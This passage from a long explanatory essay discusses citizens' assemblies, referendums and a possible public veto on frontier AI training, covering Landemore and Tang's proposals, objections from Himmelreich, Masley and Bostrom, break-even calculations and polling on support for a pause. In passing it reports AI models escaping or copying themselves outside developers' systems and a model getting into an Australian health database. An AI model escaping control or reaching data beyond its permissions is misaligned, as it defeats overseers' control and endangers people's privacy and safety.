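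Finally, the members decide. DemocracyNext's *AI Governance* describes the aim as common ground that a supermajority can support. In Taiwan, each table had to agree on something everyone there could live with. A language model combined the proposals from all the rooms the same day, and 85 per cent of the assembly agreed with the combined package. It would label unsigned advertisements as probable scams, make platforms liable for losses from unsolicited deepfakes, and slow down services that didn't comply. Legislators from several parties then passed the law. Tang, the minister who championed the process, says that impersonation advertisements fell by 94 per cent within a year. Some of the fall may have had other causes, but few assemblies have any measured results.

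Tang notes that when everyone at a table must be able to live with a proposal, "the most drastic proposals never rise above the table level". Suppose 10 per cent of people could not accept a halt to AI development under any circumstances. A random table of ten has a 35 per cent chance of including none of them, so the proposal could survive at about 15 of the 44 tables. If 30 per cent could not accept a halt, it could survive at only about one. The same rule would also eliminate proposals to let companies do whatever they like. An assembly run this way will probably recommend some kind of slowdown, even if a majority of its members would have voted for a halt.

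The luck of the draw can also decide the result when an assembly needs a fixed majority. The specimen clause lets a panel of 150 end a pause early if two thirds agree. If 70 per cent of the public would support ending it after hearing the evidence, about one panel in six would still fall short of two thirds. With panels of 447, about one in eighteen would. Close votes might therefore justify a second, independent panel.

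### Landemore's three tiers

A month before the essay with Tang, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* set out how a global process could start quickly. She would prefer in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible, followed by a global one, but fears there may not be time, so her plan has three tiers that run at different speeds.

The first is an online consultation through the AI companies' own chatbots, which already reach more people than any government or broadcaster. ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. The chatbots would ask people what they want AI to do for them, "if anything", what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. Within months, the answers could produce an interim draft of a global constitution for AI that shows regional differences.

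In the second tier, people would deliberate together online, with AI systems facilitating, and correct the first draft. The third tier would consist of local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. Their results would go to a final global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. If powerful AI arrived sooner than expected, the world would at least have the first draft.

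There is some evidence that the early tiers are feasible. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on principles from about 1,000 Americans, and it was less biased in some areas than Anthropic's standard model. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. Meta had already gathered nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to deliberate about harassment in virtual reality. But Anthropic chose not to consult the public on the new constitution for Claude it published in January 2026, though it could have done so cheaply. A small internal team wrote the document with a few outside experts.

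Landemore concedes that if companies ran the first tier, the participants might not represent humanity and the resulting text would have limited legitimacy. The models aren't neutral either. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 of them with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that some were more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth. If a single company's model wrote the draft, outsiders would have no independent record to check it against. Having several models argue with one another would leave more of a record, but a few companies would still control them all. She wants the UN to convene the last assembly so that the companies don't control the process.

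A survey of chatbot users has a further problem if the subject is a pause, because it would miss people who refuse to use AI, and they are probably more likely than others to want it stopped. The three questions also cover what AI should be for and who should govern it, but not how fast companies should build it. A company preparing to sell shares has little reason to add that question.

Unlike a treaty, the final constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners invoke, so violating it damages a state's reputation. She adds that countries that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable chip deals. Such a text would be at level 1 on the scale by Ovadya and colleagues, where the public informs a decision that others make.

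This seems weak for a body meant to set the pace of frontier AI development, but it is consistent with the stag hunt. If governments really prefer a shared slowdown, they can learn from a widely supported text what everyone else expects and where the limit lies, and they will keep to it without a court to enforce it. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they will keep racing even after they sign it.

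The public's role has grown since an earlier version of the plan. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) proposed that a global assembly agree on the boundaries of AI and a universal bill of rights, while local assemblies wrote policies for their own countries. The UN would commission the process, and experts in AI and participatory democracy would design it. Former assembly members would join the governing body. The 2023 plan concerned the rules for AI's development, whereas the 2026 essay with Tang is about its speed.

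### Which decisions suit an assembly

A citizens' assembly can decide how much risk its country should accept, but it can't work out over a weekend why a model escaped. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four tasks that people often treat as one: deciding what society values and what risk it will bear for it, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing an emergency response, and reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.

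Xiyue would give assemblies the first and last tasks, because these require judgement about values and members can take their time. Diagnosis needs specialists who can work quickly, and sharing the details of a security hole with 150 assembly members could create new dangers. Responsibility for emergencies is harder to assign, because officials must act fast but still need public authority. Xiyue argues that an assembly should set the limits of emergency action in advance.

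For example, an assembly could decide that if a model copies itself outside its developer's systems, the regulator may suspend the model's training for up to 30 days and must publish its reasons within a week. Officials could then act as quickly as the Commerce Department did in June, and the assembly would check afterwards whether the evidence had met the standard. The jailbreak report that apparently prompted the June order might well not have met it.

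Given this division, the specimen clause should not leave it to a citizens' assembly to find that developers have met the safety conditions, because that is mostly a diagnosis. It would be better for the assembly to write the conditions, for independent specialists to test the models against them, and for the assembly to review whether the tests were honest. Landemore and Tang's witness could work the same way, with evaluators reporting what the companies did and citizens judging whether the evaluators are credible.

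The line between values and facts won't always be clear. An assembly might accept a one in 10,000 chance of losing control of a model. Specialists would then have to judge whether a given model met that limit, and they might disagree widely. If they did, whoever chose the specialists would in effect make the decision. The assembly should therefore also decide what happens when specialists disagree, for instance that training waits until most of them put the risk below the limit. Citizens are as entitled as anyone to make that choice, which is about who bears the burden of proof.

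### From an assembly to a referendum

A referendum gives every voter a say, but most will have spent little time on the question. A citizens' assembly lets a small group study it in depth, though the rest of the public hasn't agreed to be bound by the group's conclusions. Ireland has combined the two. Its constitution can change only by referendum, and Landemore and colleagues credit the 2012 assembly on marriage equality and the 2016 assembly on abortion with leading to successful votes. The first was a convention in which a third of the members were politicians. In 2015, 62 per cent of voters approved same-sex marriage, and in 2018, 66 per cent approved removing the constitutional ban on abortion.

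The Irish assemblies couldn't call a referendum themselves. In the abortion case, a parliamentary committee studied the assembly's recommendations, and the government and parliament then put an amendment to the people. Politicians could have stopped the process at either point. They could also change an assembly's wording, and voters could reject the result. In 2024 voters rejected two amendments, on the family and on care, that the government had reworded from an assembly's proposals.

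A law on AI could give the assembly a stronger position. The specimen clause allows 90 days before a ballot, and the state could use the first eight weeks for an assembly to write the question, the conditions for ending the pause and a short statement of the arguments on each side. The legislature could not edit any of these. That would leave about five weeks for the campaign. The assembly could reconvene before the pause expired and recommend whether voters should renew it.

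The assembly could also replace the petition as the way to trigger a referendum. A panel that met every year could call one if two thirds of its members thought it was necessary. Rich campaigners can pay people to collect signatures, but they couldn't buy seats on a panel chosen by lottery. Voters would still make the final decision, which partly answers the complaint that nobody elected the panel.

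### Four objections

Most assemblies only advise. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate is the usual cautionary example, because President Macron had promised to pass on its proposals "without filter". Its 150 members met for seven long weekends and produced 149 proposals. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of government by lottery, says that more than 60 per cent of them are now implemented in policy. That is an advocate's figure, and it may count measures that ministers weakened or that never became law. But in early 2021 the members themselves gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

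Online consultation has the same weakness. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that digital platforms can attract many participants but give them no real influence unless an institution commits to act. Governments could write that commitment into law before the assembly meets. A rule sending proposals to a referendum unchanged would have protected the French assembly's work when the president changed his mind. Few governments have been willing to promise that much, and one that expected an assembly to recommend a halt to AI development would be especially reluctant.

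Another objection is that whoever convenes an assembly frames its question. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 Americans who would choose three constitutions for AI models, the written principles that developers train models to follow. The council would select from existing drafts, some of them from frontier companies, and could not write its own. AI experts in government and industry would compile its members' training materials. Members might therefore never hear the case for not building the next model, even if they deliberated independently.

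Assemblies can reduce this problem by letting members change the question and call their own witnesses. Critics and developers could also each write part of the briefing. According to the Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026), a review board of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, heard scientists attack and defend genetic research in 1976 and settled on safeguards close to the scientists' own. Someone other than a developer should still choose the first question.

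Assemblies are also slow. The proposed American council would train its members for three months before they started work, and a developer could finish a training run in that time. Larger assemblies take longer still, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI tools for summarising discussion now allow tens of thousands of people to take part while keeping small groups, and Taiwan's same-day synthesis suggests that the last stage can be quick. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes a cheaper option, an expert body that pays existing assemblies to take up AI questions. The council's two-year terms would also help, because members would already know the subject when an incident occurred. But members need time to learn and argue however good the software is, and Xiyue's division of tasks is a better answer than trying to make an assembly work as fast as a regulator.

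The political scientist Henry Farrell and other critics object to the emphasis on panels. They think enthusiasts for assemblies want democracy without the contest for power. These critics follow the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that a public forms when people recognise a shared problem and organise to deal with it. Such publics last for years. Their members have interests, belong to churches, unions or parties, and learn to compromise because they will meet the same opponents again. A panel chosen by lot disbands when its work is done.

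One of the critics' examples is the American debate over an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, then had to share it with patients and donors' families. After a decade, it produced a compromise that most of them could accept. Frontier developers will not wait ten years for a public to form. But the critics are right about what happens after an assembly votes. If 150 residents recommend a pause and then disperse, the companies will still have their lobbyists, and a legislator who ignores the recommendation will lose votes only if an organised group makes sure of it.

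Supporters can make assemblies more permanent and involve people with a stake in the outcome. Tang says Taiwan's digital ministry now holds an assembly for each category of AI risk and draws on people harmed by AI systems. A referendum would also bring in parties, unions and campaign groups, because winning one requires a campaign. That would restore much of the contest for power that critics say assemblies lack, but it would bring back the advertising money that choosing members by lottery was meant to keep out.

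## The case against a public veto

A public veto would let a majority stop work that other people want to do or hope to benefit from. Some opponents would accept a pause ordered by a regulator and object only to giving the public that power. Others think any compulsory stop would do more harm than good. Their arguments about delay apply as much to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as to a referendum.

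### Freedom from the majority's permission

People in a liberal society can usually study and build what they like without asking anyone. A chemist doesn't need her neighbours' approval for an experiment that can't hurt them. This freedom matters most for work the neighbours dislike or don't understand, because popular opinion is a poor guide to which ideas will prove true or useful. The blogger Andy Masley remarks in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* that a chatbot built to match the median American's views would be unsure about evolution. American free-speech law may also protect some AI work, but the moral argument for this freedom doesn't depend on that law.

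Masley distinguishes two ideas of democracy. Pluralist democracy gives people with very different beliefs control over their government, while stopping them from forcing one way of life on each other. Homogenising democracy identifies the majority's values and imposes them on everyone else. He imagines a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim, where residents vote on every new building. The Muslims want to buy land for a mosque, but most of their neighbours think Islam sends people to hell, so the mosque probably never gets built.

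Masley sees the same impulse in some campaigns against data centres. About a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily, and campaigners who insist that "no one is asking for these" leave those people out of the debate. If a quarter of the public likes a product, half hates it and the rest don't care, he thinks banning it on those grounds would be obviously wrong.

This argument works for the mosque because the building doesn't endanger anyone who votes against it. A superintelligence that escaped human control could kill people who had never used AI. Masley accepts this difference: he thinks ordinary people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours can get nuclear weapons, and he worries about AI companies imposing existential risks "that citizens never signed up for". His argument therefore leaves voters a fair claim to decide on a danger they all share, but not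 on whether other people may use a chatbot or what it may tell them.

It would be hard to hold voters to that limit. Masley warns that people who dislike an activity tend to exaggerate its side effects, and he thinks most of the horror stories about data centres prove unfounded when checked. Voters could likewise cite a risk of extinction they barely believe in to stop a technology they find distasteful. The specimen clause reduces the damage such votes could do, because it covers only very large training runs and leaves existing models on sale. It can't control voters' motives, and probably no rule could, since ballots are secret.

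### Whether democracy requires a vote

Democracies make most of their decisions without a popular vote, including which medicines to license. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls for more people to take part directly in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that AI creates no special need for the legitimacy that direct participation is meant to provide, and that existing institutions already do much of what such participation is meant to do. He also argues that participation uses a lot of resources, overlooks some moral problems while creating others, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that led people to call for it.

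Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, report Himmelreich's argument that AI never has pervasive effects on people's lives by itself, because it always works inside an institution, such as a welfare office, that already had power over them. They reply that social media networks could not exist in their present form without their algorithms. Frontier AI is an even harder case for his argument. The OpenAI model that got into an Australian health database was not working for any institution that the patients could vote on.

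His claim of redundancy is also weak here. Wielinga and Buijsman point out that a democratic law leaves many choices open. A legislature that requires watermarks on AI-generated text hasn't agreed that employers may replace translators with AI. Training is another such gap. No authority in the United States or Europe licenses it, so a public decision on it would duplicate very little.

The objection about resources is stronger. Himmelreich notes that the people AI treats worst often lack "the time, the money, the relevant social capital" to organise, so participation can give better-off people more influence. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and focusing on giving them control over AI, which takes less work than helping to design it. Voting yes or no takes even less work, though the campaign would still favour people with money.

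Himmelreich's last objection is that wider participation won't necessarily fix injustices such as discriminatory hiring software. This mostly doesn't apply to a right to pause, which has a different purpose. Lin adds, in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, that Himmelreich examines only one form of democratic governance, direct and broad participation.

Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. For frontier AI, that might mean publishing the American testing framework, making officials give reasons for orders like the one Anthropic received in June, and letting affected people challenge those orders. An agency reformed this way could still order a pause, but citizens would have no remedy if it refused. In September 2026, the president who appoints the relevant officials was calling the danger a hoax.

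The Odyssean Institute, which develops methods for public deliberation, shares Himmelreich's low opinion of existing exercises but draws the opposite conclusion, that participation should carry real authority. It likens OpenAI's "Democratic Inputs" programme, whose participants could only advise, to market research. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* that eight common sceptical arguments rest on misconceptions, though they allow that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

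Wielinga and Buijsman think having a say matters apart from its results. They cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups could discuss and change how an algorithm divided goods. Eighty per cent of the groups changed nothing, yet people considered the process significantly fairer. The participants may have just discovered that the division was already good. But if having control made the difference, a veto could be worth having even if voters almost never used it.

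### What voters know

The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that ordinary voters have little reason to inform themselves, because one vote hardly ever changes the result. Suppose the chance of casting the deciding vote in a national referendum is one in ten million. A voter who would gain $100,000 from the right outcome then gains one cent, on average, by voting correctly, which is too little to justify weeks of reading about AI.

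The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks citizens are entitled to competent political decisions, just as a defendant is entitled to a competent jury, because the state imposes those decisions by force. By that reasoning, a careless vote on superintelligence could wrong everybody. Brennan is willing to consider epistocracy, which gives more power to people who know more.

Somin's calculation changes if voters care about other people. If the right decision would save 30 million lives, the same one-in-ten-million chance saves three lives on average, which is a strong reason to spend a few weeks reading. Many people still won't do it, but self-interest is no longer a reason not to.

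Large groups can judge better than their members, but the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem supports this only if people don't share a bias. If each of 10,001 voters has a 51 per cent chance of being right and they err independently, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. That falls to about 2 per cent if each voter has a 49 per cent chance.

Opponents of a public veto think voters share a bias, because people notice harms more easily than missed benefits. When a badly tested drug kills a patient, the victim can be identified, but someone who dies because a good drug arrived two years late usually never learns that it would have saved them. Similarly, the public could read about the Hugging Face breach but would never hear about a cure that a cancelled AI model would have found. Voters might therefore stop AI too readily, and adding more voters wouldn't correct the bias.

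Expert agencies are prone to excessive caution too, so taking the decision away from voters wouldn't cure it. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (Astral Codex Ten), an account of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, describes how American nuclear regulators prevented major accidents partly by preventing nearly all new plants. He thinks the Food and Drug Administration keeps medicines safe but causes hundreds of thousands of deaths through delay. But he also suggests that people who fear AI might destroy the world should perhaps accept such caution.

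A better reply to the competence objection is that acceptable risk is partly a question of value. Two people might agree that a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a 30 per cent chance of curing Alzheimer's disease, and still disagree about whether to build it. An essay from Publix, a Berlin journalism centre, similarly argues that good collective decisions about AI need value judgements as well as technical expertise. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes the complaint that rule by the knowledgeable may produce worse results from the complaint that it may wrongly impose some people's values on others, whatever the results. An excellent record among experts would answer the first complaint but not the second.

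People who make this reply have to accept the public's actual values, including ones they dislike. Masley quotes an interview in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, recalls setting up an outside ethics board at Google. Campaigners objected to a conservative member's views on gender and sexuality, and half the board had left within about a week.

The reply is also limited because people need roughly correct facts to vote according to their values. Someone who would accept a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction but not a 10 per cent risk can't know how to vote until she knows which estimate is closer to the truth. The competence objection therefore counts heavily against a referendum called by petition and held after a short advertising campaign, but much less against one held after specialists have published their estimates and a citizens' assembly has spent weeks questioning them.

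### The cost of waiting

ITIF, a think tank that technology companies help to fund, opposed the Sanders–Casar bill. It argued against delay, saying that AI's benefits are "already tangible" while many of the worst risks remain speculative. It wants safety research to continue alongside development, and it warned that China would not stop.

The comparison is lopsided because the tangible benefits come from existing models, while the risks that worry Sanders come mostly from stronger ones. The benefits of stronger models are also predictions. ITIF could fairly answer that past progress makes those predictions credible, but recent escapes by AI models make some of the risks credible too.

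In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the comparison between superintelligence and Russian roulette, because declining to play roulette is safe, while 170,000 people die each day without superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient who will die of heart disease without surgery but might die at once from the operation. Waiting for a better surgeon makes sense only if the operation gets safer faster than the patient gets sicker.

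His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 years if superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If building it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it still raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, building it would raise life expectancy at any risk below a third.

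The choice between now and never leaves out waiting, so Bostrom adds safety progress. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*, the best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the fraction inside the brackets is 1 or less, waiting isn't worthwhile. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives about eight months. If the risk halves each year, it gives two and a half years, because waiting achieves more. If the risk falls by only a hundredth each year, it recommends launching at once, since a delay would cost lives and barely improve safety.

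One of Bostrom's simplifications exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. He sets *m*₀ at 1/40 to match the 40 years that people have left, which implies that 2.5 per cent of them die every year. That would be over 200 million deaths a year, but the real number is about 62 million. With the real death rate, the formula gives about 11 years instead of eight months. Eleven years is too long, because people alive today will die at a faster rate as they age, so the answer on his other assumptions lies somewhere in between.

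Bostrom also finds that caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, though it can shorten the delay if life after superintelligence would be much better. Reluctance to gamble one's remaining years also favours waiting. Giving priority to the worst off favours haste, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

Nick Bostrom supports pausing in some cases. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the real thing. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A public veto could be hard to use at that stage, because the system would exist only inside a company and voters might not know about it.

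### A break-even calculation

A rougher calculation with illustrative numbers makes it easier to see which assumptions matter. If advanced AI would halve deaths in a world of 8.3 billion people where 62 million die each year, a one-year delay would mean 31 million more deaths, or about 0.4 per cent of the population. The delay would prevent as many expected deaths as it caused if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by about 0.4 percentage points, for example from 5 per cent to 4.6.

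| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| One-year delay; AI would halve deaths | 0.37 |
| AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths | 0.07 |
| AI would prevent all deaths | 0.75 |
| AI would halve deaths but only postpone them by ten years, while the average person has 40 years left | 0.09 |
| The delay lasts ten years | 3.7 |
| 10¹⁶ future people count equally | 0.0000003 |

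Changing the medical assumptions moves the answer by a factor of about ten, while using Bostrom's own earlier estimate of how many people could live on Earth to count future people moves it by a factor of a million. If those future people count, almost any delay that makes AI safer is worth it, provided it doesn't create other dangers to humanity.

The size of the initial risk limits how long a pause can be justified. If Dean Ball's figure of 0.01 per cent were the chance of everyone dying, eliminating that risk would justify a delay of only about ten days. The 10 per cent risk that many experts give would justify a delay of up to 27 years, but only if the pause eliminated all of it.

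The 31 million figure also assumes that a pause would hold back all of AI's medical benefits. A pause on frontier training would leave doctors and scientists with the models they already had. If drug trials and hospitals are the bottleneck, a year without new models might delay medical progress by much less than a year. But a pause might also make AI more dangerous. Chips would keep improving while training stopped, so developers could make a sudden leap when the pause ended, and people would have had less practice with intermediate models.

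In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, who argued for collective consent in 2025, is scathing about Bostrom's paper. He objects that it leaves out future generations and what people actually want. He expects that an average person, offered a chance to live to 1,000 in return for even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, would think the question mad. This is a guess, as is the assumption that people would accept the gamble once they understood it. Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

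Bostrom openly limits his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to people alive today and says it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In a note to the forum version, he adds that other important factors would affect which timing was best overall. Häggström considers this an evasion, because the limited analysis is the one policymakers will read.

The surgery comparison supports Häggström. A surgeon who thinks an operation is worthwhile still needs the patient's permission, and the patient may refuse for reasons the surgeon considers foolish. Bostrom's calculation may be a good argument for voting to go ahead, but it doesn't show that a developer may go ahead without asking the public. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that a risk of a few per cent can be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival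 should accept even more. This is another reason to ask the public, because an ageing billionaire may be willing to take more risk than a child should bear.

The argument from delay is strongest for people who are dying. A healthy majority could vote for a five-year pause that barely affects its members but takes away a cancer patient's only hope. Unlike the Muslims in Masley's town, this minority would lose their lives. They would be outvoted, and compensation would not help them. Exempting medical AI from the pause would protect some of them, but not those whose cure depended on the same general-purpose model that voters feared.

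### A stop that never ends

A lawful halt could continue after the reason for it has gone. In the debate that Astral Codex Ten describes, Matthew Barnett pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, including the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and several bans on genetic engineering.

Bostrom describes two ways a temporary pause could last longer than intended. People might keep putting off its end, like a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always waits another minute. Or each generation of decision-makers might be too young and healthy to gain much from haste, and leave the decision to successors in the same position. He thinks competition would normally end such delays, but a single body that controlled the timing might continue them indefinitely. An electorate is somewhat safer than a committee here, because it always includes people who are old or ill.

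He also thinks a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it results from a broad political movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials impose it for technical reasons. This is harder for supporters of a public veto to answer than his previous point, because winning a referendum usually takes a movement. Nora Belrose, another participant in the 2023 debate, predicted that the decision to lift a pause would become a culture-war issue with almost no connection to the state of safety research.

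Companies and governments could also abuse the power. The leading developer might fund a campaign for a suspension because it could keep selling the best model while its rivals were unable to catch up. A government might exempt its armed forces, and Bostrom fears this would push AI towards destructive uses with less public oversight. Enforcement could require surveillance that a later government might turn against its critics. A carefully worded law could bind the military too and restrict inspections to large data centres, although a government that wanted to cheat would be well placed to do so.

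Alexander thought fears of a world dictatorship were silly, because global treaties usually fail when countries refuse to sign them or ignore them. He also thought voters who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban once it affected their laptops. He expected better chips and training methods to make any pause temporary. But he admitted that people a century ago would have been surprised at how thoroughly California stopped housebuilding.

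A pause may be hard to lift and an AI system may be impossible to recall, but people living under a bad law can still change it. Suppose a one-year pause has a one in ten chance of lasting 20 years longer than it should. At the earlier rough figure of 31 million lives lost per year of delay, that adds an average loss of 62 million lives. To be justified, the pause would then have to cut the risk of extinction by about 1.1 percentage points instead of 0.4. Someone who puts that risk at 10 per cent might well expect a pause to achieve this, while someone who accepts Ball's estimate would not.

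On Bostrom's assumptions, a permanent stop would deprive each person alive today of about 1,360 of a possible 1,400 years of life, which makes it almost as bad for them as extinction. For someone who cares about future generations, it is much less bad than extinction, because billions of descendants would still live ordinary lives. Alexander doubts that those lives would go well. In 2023 he put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent, but he saw a greater than 50 per cent chance that a world without advanced AI would be dead or in steep decline within a century. He still thought short, carefully designed pauses could help.

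The fear of a permanent stop is a much stronger objection to a prior consent rule than to the specimen clause. Apathy or deadlock can prolong a stop indefinitely under a prior consent rule, whereas suspensions under the specimen clause lapse unless voters renew them. A drafter could guard against habitual renewal by requiring a larger majority each time, perhaps 55 per cent for the second year and 60 per cent for the third. But if the danger grew during those years, a minority could end the pause just when the majority had most reason to continue it.

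## Whether the public wants a pause, and how firm that view is

A right to pause AI would achieve little if voters never wanted to use it. Its advocates assume voters would want to, while some opponents fear they would use it too readily. In polls from 2025 and 2026, most Americans say AI is moving too fast. The share who want development to stop depends heavily on which other answers the poll offers.

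### Support for a pause

The polling company Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, according to Irtafax (2026). Polling began the day after Amodei published his essay. To Pontiki's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026) reports that respondents could say either that AI was already advanced enough and development should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue to bring significant benefits. More people chose a pause than continuation in every country, but that share reached 51 per cent only in Britain. The margin of error was 2.2 points, so even there the poll can't show that a majority wanted a pause.

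Three American polls asked about more specific proposals. In September, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill. Common Dreams reports that 63 per cent of Republicans supported it, as did larger shares of Democrats and independents. The proposal combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so respondents who wanted only one had to accept or reject both.

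The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters in February. It asked about a prohibition much like the one in the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which had won 64 per cent support on the safety condition in an earlier poll. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* surveyed 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025, a year before the escapes by OpenAI's models.

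| Who answered | What they could support | For | Against | Neither or unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults in six countries, September 2026 | A pause, because AI is advanced enough | 45–51% | 31–40% | The rest |
| Likely US voters, September 2026 | A pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| Likely US voters, February 2026 | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | 69% | 9% | 22% |
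| US adults, summer 2025 | A temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until regulations are stronger | 67% | 16% | 17% |

The six-country figures are nearly 20 points lower than the others, and wording probably explains much of the gap. Public First gave people a reason to continue AI development and didn't say when the pause would end. Verasight and the Future of Life Institute described a pause that would end once something reassuring had happened, and didn't mention anything people would give up in the meantime.

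A phrase like "until it is safe" also makes a proposal hard to oppose, because anyone who disagrees seems to be saying that companies should build superintelligence before they know how to control it. Only 9 per cent of the institute's respondents took that position. But supporters may disagree about how long a pause would last. Someone who thinks developers will meet the condition next year expects a brief pause, while someone who thinks nobody can ever meet it expects a permanent halt.

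All six countries Public First surveyed are Western democracies. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, including some in the Asia-Pacific region, and reports more concern than excitement about AI. But people can be concerned about AI without supporting a pause, and people in India or China might answer a question about stopping quite differently. Respondents in China might also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. Pew found that more people trusted their own country and the EU to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China, where most frontier developers work.

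### One ban against two alternatives

The clearest evidence on how wording affects answers comes from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). The institute, an American think tank, asked 1,007 likely voters about the same ban twice on 10–11 June, each time paired with a different alternative. The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than today's, until further research proved that they would be safe.

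One question compared the ban with no regulation, under which users alone would be responsible for anything illegal they did with AI. The other compared it with compulsory guardrails, which would require developers to adopt safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including protection against the models being used for bioweapons or escaping human control.

| Alternative to the ban | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
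| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Compulsory guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

At least 42 per cent of the sample must have chosen the ban in one question and not in the other. The same effect was smaller for local data centres. 57 per cent supported banning them when the alternative was a centre with no AI rules, but 38 per cent did when the centre's AI systems would be subject to guardrails. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that voters were rejecting the unregulated option more than calling for a ban. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* similarly sees demand for "rules, not bans" in a nine-country survey.

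This reading is probably right for many voters, but the guardrails option promised rules that would keep AI from escaping human control, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. A person who wants a pause because developers can't control their models would prefer a law that ensured they could. The ban might have done better against an option that only required companies to try to keep AI under control.

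In a referendum, the alternative to a pause would be the law already in force. No American statute limits frontier training, so a vote held today would be closer to the question in which the ban won easily. If Congress first passed a strict licensing law, the same voters might reject a pause by a wide margin. Companies that want to avoid a pause therefore have good reason to support regulation.

### Sponsors and missing answers

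Advocacy groups paid for several of these polls, and a sponsor can influence the result by offering a weak alternative. The Future of Life Institute reports that 80 per cent of voters chose its vision of AI, in which humans stayed in charge, companies were accountable, and children and privacy had strong protection. Ten per cent chose the opposing vision, in which progress was fast and markets decided what worked. The result shows that few people wanted AI without rules, but it provides almost no evidence about support for a pause.

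Mentioning a drawback can also change people's answers. *Instead of Listening to Americans*, by Demand Progress, a campaign group that favours regulation, reports that 79 per cent of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, but only 57 per cent wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress". The questions concern different policies, so the mention of slower progress can't explain the whole gap, but it plausibly explains some of it.

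In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). About three quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

Those answers add up to 99 per cent, so almost nobody appears as undecided. Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people a similar question in March and included "not sure" as an option. Fifteen per cent chose it, and 57 per cent said "too fast". Among those who did not choose "not sure", 67 per cent said "too fast", slightly more than in October. The seven-point rise between the two polls is therefore not good evidence that worry grew after a summer of AI incidents.

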